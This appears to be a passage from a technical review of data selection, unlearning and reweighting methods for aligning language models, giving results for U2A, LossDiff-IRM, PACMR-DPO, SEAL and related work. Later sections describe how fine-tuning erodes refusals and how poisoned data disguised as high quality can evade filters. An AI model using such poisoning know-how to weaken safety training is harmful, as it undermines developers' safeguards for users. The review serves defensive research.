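Before unlearning, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of good and rejected responses. For SafeRLHF, 65% of the mixture consisted of rejected responses, and 65% of those were then available for unlearning. They chose these proportions by comparing 40 combinations on the alignment test set. The results therefore show how well U2A repairs a model that has recently learned bad behaviour from known texts, which is probably easier than removing behaviour learned in pretraining.

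They combined U2A with gradient ascent, NPO and GradDiff. GradDiff adds ordinary training on other data to gradient ascent. The table compares average rewards for Llama 3.1 8B. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and "retrained" means fine-tuned again without the texts to be unlearned.

| Method | SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −19.8 | −5.0 |
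| Retrained | −17.9 | −3.3 |
| Gradient ascent | −18.0 | −4.8 |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | −7.6 | 1.1 |
| GradDiff | −18.5 | −2.3 |
| GradDiff with U2A | −12.6 | 1.2 |
| NPO | −18.0 | −4.6 |
| NPO with U2A | −13.8 | −0.2 |
| PPO | −8.6 | −1.3 |
| DPO | −7.2 | −0.3 |

On SafeRLHF, U2A greatly improved every unlearning method, and with gradient ascent it came close to DPO. But by one measure, the model still gave harmful answers to 16% of the test requests, compared with none after DPO.

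U2A was much less successful with Llama 2. Gradient ascent with U2A raised the reward from −20.4 to only −16.0, while DPO raised it to −8.1. NPO with U2A barely changed the reward, at −19.6. Yet by the same measure, gradient ascent with U2A reduced harmful answers from 84% to 11%. The model may have stopped giving harmful answers without learning what to write instead, which is the drawback that *Large Language Model Unlearning* acknowledges.

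Feng and colleagues also report SafeRLHF results on a different reward scale, where gradient ascent with U2A beat DPO for both models, scoring 1.5 against −2.3 for Llama 2. U2A raised Llama 2's reward by 7.3 points, but one measure of attack success fell only from 54% to 53%. The comparison with DPO depends on the evaluation, and a higher reward does not always mean a safer model.

### Results on helpfulness

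U2A did better on UltraFeedback. With gradient ascent, it gave Llama 3.1 a higher reward than DPO did, though the win rates against GPT-4 were close, at 21.3% and 19.1%. The same combination gave Qwen2.5-14B a higher reward than DPO did (−2.3 compared with −2.8) but a lower win rate (9.6% compared with 10.7%). These results suggest the two methods are about equally good on this dataset.

U2A raised the reward most in Llama 3.1, but it also raised that model's perplexity. Perplexity was 2.8 with plain gradient ascent and 9.4 with U2A added, and it rose by a similar amount when U2A was added to GradDiff and NPO. In Llama 2, adding U2A to gradient ascent lowered perplexity from 3.5 to 2.6, but the reward rose by only about one point. Higher perplexity means that the text is less predictable, and human ratings would help to show whether readers find such text better or worse.

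### Is it selection or unlearning?

Retraining Llama 3.1 without the unlearned texts raised its reward on SafeRLHF by 1.9 points, while gradient ascent with U2A raised it by 12.2. Most of U2A's improvement therefore cannot come from removing the texts' influence. U2A uses the texts as examples of what to avoid, much as DPO uses the rejected response in each pair.

The experiments also don't establish that the models forgot the texts. Feng and colleagues tested this with a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. On SafeRLHF, the attack did about as well as guessing against the Llama 2 starting model (AUC 0.49), so it already failed before unlearning and could not show whether unlearning worked.

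The evidence on selection is better. Adding U2A to plain gradient ascent raised the SafeRLHF reward by 10.4 points with Llama 3.1. That gain may not come from selection alone, because U2A also learns weights and uses a reward model, which plain gradient ascent does not. The most useful test is an ablation that compares the texts with the highest marginal gains to the same number of random texts. The high-gain texts gave a larger improvement, and Feng and colleagues found that adding too many low-gain texts made the improvement level off or reverse. A relatively small number of high-gain texts seems to provide most of the benefit.

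This control matters because unlearning fewer texts can work well even when they are chosen at random. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, removed hazardous biological knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its error rate on four-choice questions. The rate started at 35%, and a model that had forgotten everything would get 75% wrong by guessing. Unlearning the full set of texts raised the error rate to 69.5%. Unlearning a random 5% raised it to 72.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across five draws. Three selection methods, based on gradient size, typicality and memorisation, gave between 69.5% and 73.8%.

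Small subsets needed more passes to match the full set, which normally takes one. With 1% of the texts, Pal and colleagues needed over 70. They attribute the match to repeated keywords, because unlearning a list of keywords taken from the texts achieved most of the same result. In some cases, later fine-tuning on unrelated data brought the knowledge back faster after unlearning a small subset than after unlearning the full set. U2A's selections could have the same weakness.

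These results do not contradict the U2A ablation. None of the three selection methods scored texts by their effect on an outer objective, and random selection was already close to the maximum of 75%, which left little room for improvement. The tasks also differ, since almost any text about dangerous viruses can be used to erase knowledge of viruses, but a rejected response to an ordinary question may contain a lot that the model should keep.

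The ablation supports the ranking, but it does not test whether rescoring in rounds or learning the weights adds anything, or whether influence scores are needed. The share of low-reward tokens predicted which groups were worth unlearning, so an obvious alternative is to unlearn the texts with the highest share. This needs a reward model but no gradients for scoring, and it was not among the baselines. If it worked as well as U2A, the two-level calculation would be unnecessary for selection.

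Gradient ascent and NPO should start from the same scores, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the unlearning method's effect. With U2A on SafeRLHF, Llama 3.1 reached −7.6 with gradient ascent and −13.8 with NPO. This gap suggests that the unlearning method matters as well as the choice of texts, although the learning rates differed and later rounds could have selected different texts.

### Adding good examples

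Feng and colleagues acknowledge that U2A has no clear advantage over DPO and PPO when it uses only rejected responses. They therefore added positive examples in increasing amounts, using gradient ascent with U2A on UltraFeedback.

| Positive examples | Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Win rate against GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward, Qwen2.5-14B | Win rate against GPT-4, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 21.3% | −2.3 | 9.6% |
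| 20% | 1.5 | 21.8% | −1.9 | 10.5% |
| 40% | 2.2 | 22.6% | −1.6 | 10.4% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 22.4% | −1.6 | 11.3% |

The rewards rose steadily, with most of the increase coming by 40%, but the win rates improved by only one or two points. Feng and colleagues write that U2A had a significant advantage once it used as many positive examples as DPO and PPO, but their results stop at 60%.

Even without these examples, U2A depends indirectly on positive data. Its outer objective needs a reward model, and developers usually train reward models on preference pairs, which contain both good and bad responses. U2A saves developers from collecting good responses if a suitable reward model already exists. A developer who has to collect preference pairs to train one could use the same pairs for DPO.

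### Running time

U2A appears to take no longer than DPO. On SafeRLHF with Llama 3.1, one pass with gradient ascent and U2A took 18 minutes for 4,069 samples. DPO took the same time for 2,407 samples, and Feng and colleagues estimate that it would take 31 minutes for 4,069. PPO took 112 minutes for 2,407 samples, or 186 including training its reward model. The 112-minute figure is the fairer comparison, because U2A needs a reward model too. On UltraFeedback, U2A took 270 minutes for 27,351 samples, compared with an estimated 349 for DPO.

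The difference in sample numbers also affects the comparison of results. DPO matched or beat U2A on SafeRLHF with about 60% as many samples, although each DPO sample contains two responses.

In a separate test with Llama 2, Feng and colleagues trained until the model reached a fixed alignment score. Plain gradient ascent needed 142 rounds of 167 seconds each, while U2A needed 46 rounds of 248 seconds, which cut the total time from 6.6 hours to 3.2. They report a saving of about 90% compared with PPO and DPO. However, DPO's final reward for Llama 2 was about eight points higher than U2A's on the SafeRLHF scale used in the first table.

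## Choosing and weighting preference pairs

Developers who have full preference pairs can train on them directly with DPO, but they must still decide which pairs to use and how much each should count. Gradient-based scores can guide that choice, but they are slow to compute. Zhang and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one H100 GPU to score 5,000 pairs for Llama-3.2-1B. They therefore looked for substitutes that need only forward passes, which compute the probabilities of the two responses without computing gradients.

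### Two scores without gradients

The first substitute is the loss difference. Zhang and colleagues train a second model on the validation pairs and compare its loss on a training pair $d$ with the current model's loss:

$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell_d(\theta) - \ell_d(\theta_{\text{val}}).$$

A positive value means training on the validation pairs also lowered the loss on this pair. If the pair's margin is 0.2 under the current model and 0.5 under the second model, its loss falls from 0.598 to 0.474 and the difference is 0.124. If the label is reversed, the margins are $-0.2$ and $-0.5$, the loss rises from 0.798 to 0.974, and the difference is $-0.176$.

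The link to influence is simplest when the second model is one gradient step from the current one, at $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla F$. To first order, the loss difference is $\alpha\, \nabla F^\top \nabla \ell_d$, which is the gradient dot product, signed so that helpful pairs score positive. The penalty method also compares a sample's loss under two models, but here the step follows only the validation gradient, so the score has no curvature term.

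In practice, the second model trains on the validation pairs for a whole stage. Zhang and colleagues argue that treating this stage as a single step is still a reasonable approximation, because preference training keeps both models close to the reference. Training for longer may even help, since it captures some of the loss's curvature, which the gradient at a single point misses.

The second substitute is the pair's implicit reward margin, which needs no validation data. Zhang and colleagues found its link to influence by experiment, but a short calculation suggests a reason. The margin is zero at the reference model, so to first order

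$$m_\theta(d) \approx \beta\, \Delta g_d^\top (\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is a dot product between the pair's direction and the direction in which training has moved the model so far. If the training and validation pairs come from the same dataset, the second direction should roughly match the one that lowers the validation loss. The match should worsen as training continues, because the influence score also contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows.

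The measured correlations fit this account. For Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the loss difference correlated with the gradient dot product at 0.77. For Llama-3.2-1B, the margin's correlation was 0.67 but had dropped to 0.06 after five passes through the data.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two scores in a rule called LossDiff-IRM, which keeps a pair only if it falls in the middle range of both. They measure the overlap between this selection and the gradient-based one by dividing the number of shared pairs by the size of the smaller selection. After one pass, the overlap was 0.78 for the Qwen model and 0.77 for the Llama model, compared with 0.67–0.70 for either score alone.

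Much of this overlap could arise by chance, because two random selections that each keep 60% of the pool would have an overlap of 0.6. The margin alone still had an overlap of 0.55 with the gradient-based selection when its correlation had fallen to 0.06, so the chance level was probably not far below 0.55.

Scoring the 5,000 pairs for Llama-3.2-1B took five minutes with forward passes instead of 10 hours with gradients, not counting the time to train the second model. Some of this gap probably comes from the implementation, since computing a gradient normally takes about three times as long as a forward pass, not over 100 times.

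### Fine-tuning on the selected pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on UltraFeedback, with 48,908 pairs for training and 12,227 for validation. They used five models and two training methods, DPO and SLiC, which stops training on a pair once its margin reaches 1. Another language model judged each trained model's answers against those of its SFT version. The table shows the win rates after DPO on 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The results in the last three columns come from training on the same number of pairs, between 52% and 64% of the total.

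| Model | All pairs | Random pairs | Reward-model filter | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 74.8% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 61.4% | 61.5% | 64.2% | 67.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70.5% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.9% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 75.3% | 76.0% | 81.5% | 86.1% |

The main result is an average relative increase in win rate of 13.58% over training on all the pairs. The Llama result in the table, for instance, is a relative increase of 8.2%, or 6.4 percentage points. Across all the models, both training methods and four sets of test prompts, the average gain is about 9 points. Random selection did about one point worse than using all the pairs. LossDiff-IRM beat the reward-model filter, the strongest of the simple baselines, by nearly 5 points on average, though the filter used a fairly small reward model with 1.4 billion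 parameters.

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the loss difference accounts for most of the improvement. The Llama model's win rate on UltraFeedback was 82.4% with the loss difference alone and 76.9% with the margin alone, which was slightly below the result for all the pairs. The Qwen model showed the same pattern. For the Pythia models, the margin was also useful by itself.

The method saves data but probably not computation. It makes one pass through all the training pairs and one through the validation pairs, then two through the selected pairs. With 64% of the pairs selected, that comes to about 124,000 training examples, compared with 98,000 for two passes through all the training pairs.

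Zhang and colleagues also tuned the cut-offs for each model. If they did so using the benchmark results, the comparison favours their method, because the random baseline had nothing to tune.

### Learning weights during DPO

A developer can adjust the weights of preference pairs during training instead of selecting pairs beforehand. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, worked out how the weights would need to correct for wrong labels. If 90% of annotators would prefer response A to response B, the ideal DPO margin is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. If 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, A is the recorded choice only 66% of the time, and the ideal margin drops to $\log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66$. Weighting labels in favour of A 4.6 times as much as labels in favour of B would restore the original margin.

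Qu and colleagues proved that solving a two-level problem gives this ratio if the outer objective uses clean preference labels. The proof assumes that the model can set the margin of every pair independently. It does not cover their later method, PACMR-DPO, whose outer objective uses no clean labels.

PACMR-DPO instead assumes that rewording a prompt should not change which response is better. It rewords each prompt by machine-translating it into Chinese and back into English, and leaves the responses unchanged. The model's own preference under the original prompt serves as the label, provided the model gives one response at least a 60% probability of being the better one. The outer objective is the DPO loss for that label under the reworded prompt.

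A small network sets the weight of each training pair to $\sigma(a\,m + b)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin. The network computes $a$ and $b$ from the margin and from the sum of the two implicit rewards. Its update, which happens once every 10 training steps, works as follows:

1. Take a trial step on a batch of weighted training pairs.
2. Compute the gradient $v$ of the outer objective at the new parameters.
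3. Go back to the original parameters, shift them slightly along $v$ in each direction, and measure every training pair's loss at both points.
4. Change the network so that it gives more weight to pairs whose loss is higher at $\theta + \epsilon v$ than at $\theta - \epsilon v$, and less weight to the others.

Step 3 estimates the dot product of two gradients without computing a separate gradient for each pair:

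$$v^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta) \approx \frac{\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon v) - \ell_i(\theta - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

This is the one-step lookahead described earlier, which ran on four consumer GPUs with 24 GB of memory each. It is also a more controlled version of the loss difference that takes a small step in both directions instead of running a whole stage of training. In Zhang and colleagues' timing test, it could have replaced about six hours of computing per-pair gradients with a few minutes of forward passes.

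Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the same flipped data. The table shows how often each method won. Ties were common, so a win rate below 50% can still mean more wins than losses.

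| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% flipped | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| Dr.DPO | 55.4% | 60.9% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 39.9% |
| Fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ | 55.0% | 61.5% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 37.5% |
| Learned weights, clean outer labels | 52.8% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 73.4% | 39.0% |
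| PACMR-DPO | 61.6% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

rDPO corrects the DPO loss using the true rate of flipped labels, which Qu and colleagues supplied, and Dr.DPO is another noise-resistant version of DPO. The fixed weight $\sigma(m)$ is a particularly informative baseline, because it is the formula that the PACMR-DPO network starts from. Learning improved on it by an average of 5.6 points, but most of that came from two of the six settings. With a standard error of nearly two points on each win rate, the differences in the other settings are less certain.

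The version with clean outer labels used the same network but updated it with 256 or 512 checked preference pairs. It did about as well as PACMR-DPO in four of the six settings and worse in the other two. Qu and colleagues suggest that such small sets may not represent the full range of preferences. Alternatively, the choice of outer objective may matter less than the shape of the weighting function, which gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks the same way as their labels.

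The learned weights were higher on average for correct labels than for flipped ones, but the gap shrank as the noise grew. On TL;DR, the average weights were 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones with 20% noise, and 0.56 and 0.41 with 40% noise. On HH with 40% noise, they were 0.52 and 0.50, yet PACMR-DPO still won 40.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost only 16.6%. Identifying the flipped labels can hardly explain all of that advantage.

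The outer objective can also reward mistakes, because a model that has confidently learned a wrong preference will usually keep it when the prompt is reworded. To check the signal, Qu and colleagues used models trained on the original labels. At the 60% threshold, the model's preference matched the recorded label for 83% of TL;DR pairs and 76% of HH pairs, and rewording preserved the preference in at least 94% of cases. But a model partway through training on flipped labels would be less accurate than these. Random flips are also easier to handle than systematic errors. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the model will learn to do the same, and rewording the prompt will not reveal it.

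### Changes over time and new responses

PACMR-DPO uses a pair's current margin, but two pairs with the same margin may have different histories. One margin may have risen steadily from a low start, while the other has fluctuated because the pair's label conflicts with those of similar pairs. In *Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization*, Li, Zhou and Zhao (2026) use such histories in a method called MetaPO. As Qu and colleagues describe it, the method computes weights from three features: how the margin has changed, how much learning has fluctuated, and how far the model has moved from its reference. Bi-level optimisation finds the weighting that improves the outer objective, which is performance on validation data.

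On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, MetaPO improved on strong baselines by up to 2.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two sets of general prompts. These gains are not comparable with the larger ones of LossDiff-IRM, because the baselines were different and 2.4 points is the maximum. According to Li, Zhou and Zhao, the features that track change over time account for more than 70% of the weighting decisions. However, many developers train for only one or two passes, so a pair has almost no history unless they use extra computation to measure its margin between the steps that train on it.

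The weights in MetaAPO answer a different question. Other models often wrote the responses in an existing dataset, and they may look less and less like the current model's own output as training continues. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes a small network called a meta-learner. It estimates how much new responses from the current model would help compared with the existing pair. MetaAPO uses this estimate to decide which prompts need new responses and how to weight the results. Paper Notes, a site that summarises research papers, gives the loss for one prompt as a mixture:

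$$w\,\ell_{\text{existing}} + (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{new}}.$$

The weight $w$ is high when the model fits the existing pair well, so training relies on that pair. When the fit is poor, most of the weight goes to the new pair. MetaAPO outperformed methods that used only existing pairs as well as methods that generated new ones, and it needed 42% less annotation of new responses.

MetaAPO makes better use of prompts whose existing pairs are bad than the other methods do. PACMR-DPO can only reduce the weight of a mislabelled pair, which wastes the prompt, whereas MetaAPO can replace the pair. But something still has to judge the new responses, and its mistakes can enter the data just as annotators' mistakes did.

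### Rules without an outer objective

Several selection rules use neither validation data nor a second level of optimisation. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that models tend to learn preference pairs in the same order across training runs, and treated the last pairs learned as the most difficult. Including very difficult pairs made alignment worse across four models and two datasets, though larger models could handle harder pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, drops the pairs that are too difficult, and it improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% compared with ordinary DPO.

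Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the harm to pairs that are too difficult for the model's capacity. But models also learn mislabelled pairs late, because the rest of the data contradicts them. Correcting the labels of the hardest pairs and training on them again would help separate the two explanations.

The alignment potential metric combines a reward model's opinion with the language model's. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, define it as

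$$M_{AP} = |\Delta r| - |m_\theta|,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and $m_\theta$ is the language model's implicit reward margin. The metric is high when the reward model sees a clear difference between the responses and the language model does not yet see one.

The absolute values guard against labelling errors. In one example, the reward model's margin was 6.2 in favour of a wrong answer, while the language model's was 5.5 in favour of the correct one. Without the absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and would look extremely valuable. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

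Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the top-scoring 40% of pairs. They mainly used SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and divides the log-probability of each response by its length. Compared with a random 40%, the selected pairs raised win rates by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores all the available responses to each prompt and computes the mean and variance of those scores. It discards the third of prompts with the highest variance, then keeps the half of the remainder with the highest mean. This leaves prompts whose responses are all good and differ little in score.

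This partly contradicts the alignment potential metric, which favours pairs with a large difference in reward. Both rules beat random selection in their own experiments, so the size of the difference can't be a reliable sign of value by itself. Lee and colleagues found that low variance alone was not enough. Llama-3-8B trained with SimPO on the lowest-variance third of prompts had a win rate of only 6.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 25.2% under the full rule.

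These results depend heavily on the training method. The table compares AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B when its training data is chosen with the Data Map and with other selection methods.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Random 33% | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Data Map 33% | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| All | 18.2% | 17.5% |

With SimPO, training on a random third of the data barely changed the model, so the model may have had too little training for a fair comparison. With DPO, the Data Map did better than random selection but no better than using all of the data. Lee and colleagues also repeated one set of runs with three random seeds. They label these runs as SimPO, although the numbers match their DPO results. In these runs, the Data Map beat random selection on AlpacaEval by 16.8% to 13.2%, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds.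 Their win rates on the other two benchmarks were almost the same.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added 10,000 pairs to a small starting dataset. With SimPO, adding pairs that the Llama model had generated and the metric had selected raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.0 points more than adding ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, but with DPO the advantage was only 0.2 points. SimPO results may therefore be a poor guide to how selection would affect DPO training.

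### Head-to-head results

Direct comparisons are rare. Zhang and colleagues compared LossDiff-IRM with the alignment potential metric and with RS-DPO, which samples new responses from the SFT model and uses a reward model to build pairs from them. The table shows each method's win rate over the SFT model after DPO.

| Model and method | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
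| Llama-3.1-8B, alignment potential | 80.0% | 80.9% | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RS-DPO | 76.0% | 84.8% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LossDiff-IRM | 84.0% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, alignment potential | 67.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, RS-DPO | 64.9% | 74.1% | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, LossDiff-IRM | 67.3% | 71.5% | 67.2% | 68.6% |

LossDiff-IRM was best on every benchmark for the Llama model. For Qwen, the alignment potential metric did about as well as LossDiff-IRM, even though it has no outer objective and needs no second model, although it does need a reward model. RS-DPO did better for Qwen on two of the benchmarks, but preparing its data took about twice as long.

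Qu and colleagues tested PACMR-DPO against noise-resistant versions of DPO but not against MetaPO or any selection rule. Lee and colleagues compared the Data Map only with random selection, the full dataset and simpler versions of their own rule. No study appears to have compared PACMR-DPO, MetaPO and MetaAPO directly, so there is no good basis for ranking them.

### What produces the gains

Selection could help by removing bad labels, by choosing pairs that resemble the evaluation, or by finding pairs that teach the model more.

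Zhang and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that selection works by matching the training data to the evaluation. Their validation pairs came from UltraFeedback, but the average gain was between 8 and 9 points on both UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval prompts. Adding 10,000 validation pairs from either of two other datasets also made little difference. For Pythia-2.8B, the win rate on UltraFeedback was 79.6% with the original validation set, and 78.7% and 80.1% with the larger ones.

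Errors in the validation labels did limited damage. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, the Llama model's win rate on UltraFeedback fell from 84.0% to 79.0%, still above the 77.6% it reached when trained on all the pairs. One likely reason is that random flips mostly weaken the average validation gradient without changing its direction. With 40% of the labels wrong, the wrong labels cancel most of the correct ones, leaving a fifth of the original signal.

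The validation labels started out no cleaner than the training labels, since both came from the same dataset. LossDiff-IRM may therefore be finding pairs that are consistent with the rest of the data, rather than pairs that serve a particular alignment goal. That would be useful for general helpfulness but could be a disadvantage if the developer cares about a rare type of request that most of the data doesn't cover.

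Stronger evidence comes from training on the 36% of pairs that the rule rejected. The Llama model's win rate on UltraFeedback was 64.3% with these pairs and 72.8% with the validation set, an ordinary sample with even fewer pairs. For Qwen, the figures were 54.8% and 61.7%. Training on fewer pairs therefore does not explain the poor results, so the rejected pairs were worse than average.

It is less clear why they were worse. Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause, and they clearly matter in the experiments with planted errors. LossDiff-IRM, the alignment potential metric and PACMR-DPO also all discard or downweight pairs whose rejected response the model strongly prefers, and Selective DPO probably does too. But if wrong labels were the main problem in UltraFeedback, selecting by the margin alone should have helped the 8-billion-parameter models more than it did.

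Stylistic bias in the judges could also account for part of the gains. Every benchmark here uses a language model as the judge, and such judges often rate longer answers higher. Zhang and colleagues call their win rates length-controlled, but their control is only an instruction to the judge to ignore length. If the selected pairs happen to have longer chosen responses, the trained model will write longer answers and may win more often without being more helpful. Comparing answer lengths before and after selection would be an easy first check.

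## Choosing data that preserves safety during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can weaken its refusals, even when the data contains nothing harmful. When Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to summarise everyday chats, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 30.9%. A developer can try to remove the damaging samples before training, repair the model afterwards with well-chosen refusals, or keep the questions and replace the answers.

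### Filtering out planted unsafe samples

Shen and colleagues tested SEAL, the penalty method described earlier, on a deliberately contaminated dataset. They mixed 90,000 samples from SlimOrca, an instruction dataset, with about 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to get harmful replies out of a model. They then used SEAL to rank the mixture and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the top 80%.

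GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the whole mixture, so a method that made no difference would win 50% of the time. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), SlimOrca, and HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. Of the other methods in the table, DSIR keeps samples whose words and short phrases resemble those in the trusted set, while SafeInstr adds safety examples equal to 2–3% of the dataset and removes nothing.

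| Method | HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8% | 50.8% | 56.3% |
| DSIR | 57.6% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| SafeInstr | 58.0% | 54.2% | 64.5% |
| SEAL | 60.2% | 53.9% | 69.3% |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 67.2% | 53.9% | 77.3% |

With 330 prompts, each HEx-PHI win rate has a standard error of nearly three points, so SEAL's 13-point lead over random selection is convincing. Its lead over SafeInstr is less certain. SafeInstr scored slightly higher than SEAL on HEx-PHI with Merlinite-7B (62.9% to 61.5%), as did random selection with the smaller Pythia-2.8B (55.5% to 54.5%), although SEAL did much better in both comparisons on HH. Adding a few safety examples is far simpler than ranking 112,000 samples and gave much of the same benefit, but combining the two methods worked best for Llama.

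A win rate does not measure how often a model complied with harmful requests. In one example from Shen and colleagues, both models decline to help someone hack a company, and one loses because it goes on to recommend online tutorials.

The test was also easier than most real cases. The trusted set consisted of 112,000 other samples from SlimOrca, so the good part of the pool shared its source and the unsafe part did not. A selector could therefore do well by recognising SlimOrca's style, without learning anything about safety. One of the samples SEAL ranked lowest is a harmless answer that describes an English village and calls the user "sweetie". DSIR also compares samples with the trusted set, but a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart would have been a stronger baseline.

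The 80% cut-off also happened to match the mixture, in which 80% of the samples came from SlimOrca. A developer with real data will not know the right percentage.

### When random selection did as well

Shen and colleagues varied the percentage for Merlinite-7B. To save computation, they trained the selector on a smaller model, either Pythia-2.8B or the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. The table shows gains in win rate over fine-tuning on all the data. "Safety" is the average gain on HH and HEx-PHI, and "task" is the gain on SlimOrca.

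| Data kept | Selector training | Fine-tuning | Safety gain | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, Pythia selector | 14 hours | 3 hours | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| 20%, Phi-3 selector | 20 hours | 3 hours | 14.2% | 3.3% |
| Random 20% | None | 3 hours | 15.2% | 2.9% |
| 80%, Pythia selector | 14 hours | 13 hours | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| 80%, Phi-3 selector | 20 hours | 13 hours | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Random 80% | None | 13 hours | 5.0% | 5.0% |
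| All | None | 16 hours | 0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on a random 20% of the data was as safe as fine-tuning on the 20% chosen by the learned selector. The likely reason is that three passes through 20% of the data take about 1,050 steps instead of 5,250, so the model moves less from its safe starting point. Cleaner data can't be the reason, because a random fifth of the mixture still contains about a fifth of the unsafe samples, or about 4,400. Fine-tuning on the whole mixture and stopping after 1,050 steps would test whether shorter training is the reason.

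Training on 80% of the data lasts long enough to seriously damage safety, so the choice of samples matters a great deal. The selector is therefore useful to a developer who needs most of the dataset. A developer who needs only a fifth of it could choose samples at random, finish in 3 hours instead of 17 to 23, and lose at most a couple of points on the task.

The selectors clearly transferred to a different model, but the experiment didn't include a selector trained on Merlinite itself, so it doesn't show how much effectiveness they lost in the transfer. The successful transfer is probably consistent with the earlier evidence that the value of a preference pair depends on the model. Red-teaming exchanges are likely to be bad for almost any model, whereas the differences between ordinary preference pairs are subtler.

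For a single training run, selecting 80% of the data and training on it took 27 to 33 hours in total, compared with 16 hours for training on all of it. The ranking can be reused, so the extra time matters less if a developer fine-tunes many models on the same dataset.

### Harmless data

SEAL's gain almost vanished when the pool contained no planted unsafe samples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 90% of a pool of 49,900 OpenOrca samples, using a cleaned version of Alpaca as the trusted set. SEAL's win rate on HEx-PHI was 52.6%, compared with 53.5% for random selection. On average across the three sets of prompts, SEAL gained 1.5 points over using all the data, and random selection gained 0.8.

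Many developers fine-tune on data with nothing visibly wrong with it, but harmless samples are not all equally safe to train on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that samples with large gradients did the most damage and pushed models back towards their behaviour before alignment. Samples with moderate gradients taught the task with little loss of safety. Filtering out the large-gradient samples preserved safety much better and needed no trusted set.

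SEAL may have missed such samples because its outer objective measures fit to Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. A model can fit Alpaca well while its refusals get weaker. A trusted set with many refusals would be a fairer test of whether bi-level selection can help with harmless data.

Data selection also does not stop every deliberate attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that harmful data made to look good can pass a quality filter and still weaken a model's safety.

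### Repairing a model with one refusal

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues repaired models after fine-tuning, without changing the fine-tuning data. They collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, mostly from existing red-teaming data, and had Llama 2 generate a refusal for each. They used the two-level problem described earlier to choose one of these samples. In the chosen sample, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and Llama 2 declines and tells them to follow security guidelines. They trained each damaged model on this sample alone for ten passes, which took a minute or two.

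The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with in its original form, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and after the repair.

| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
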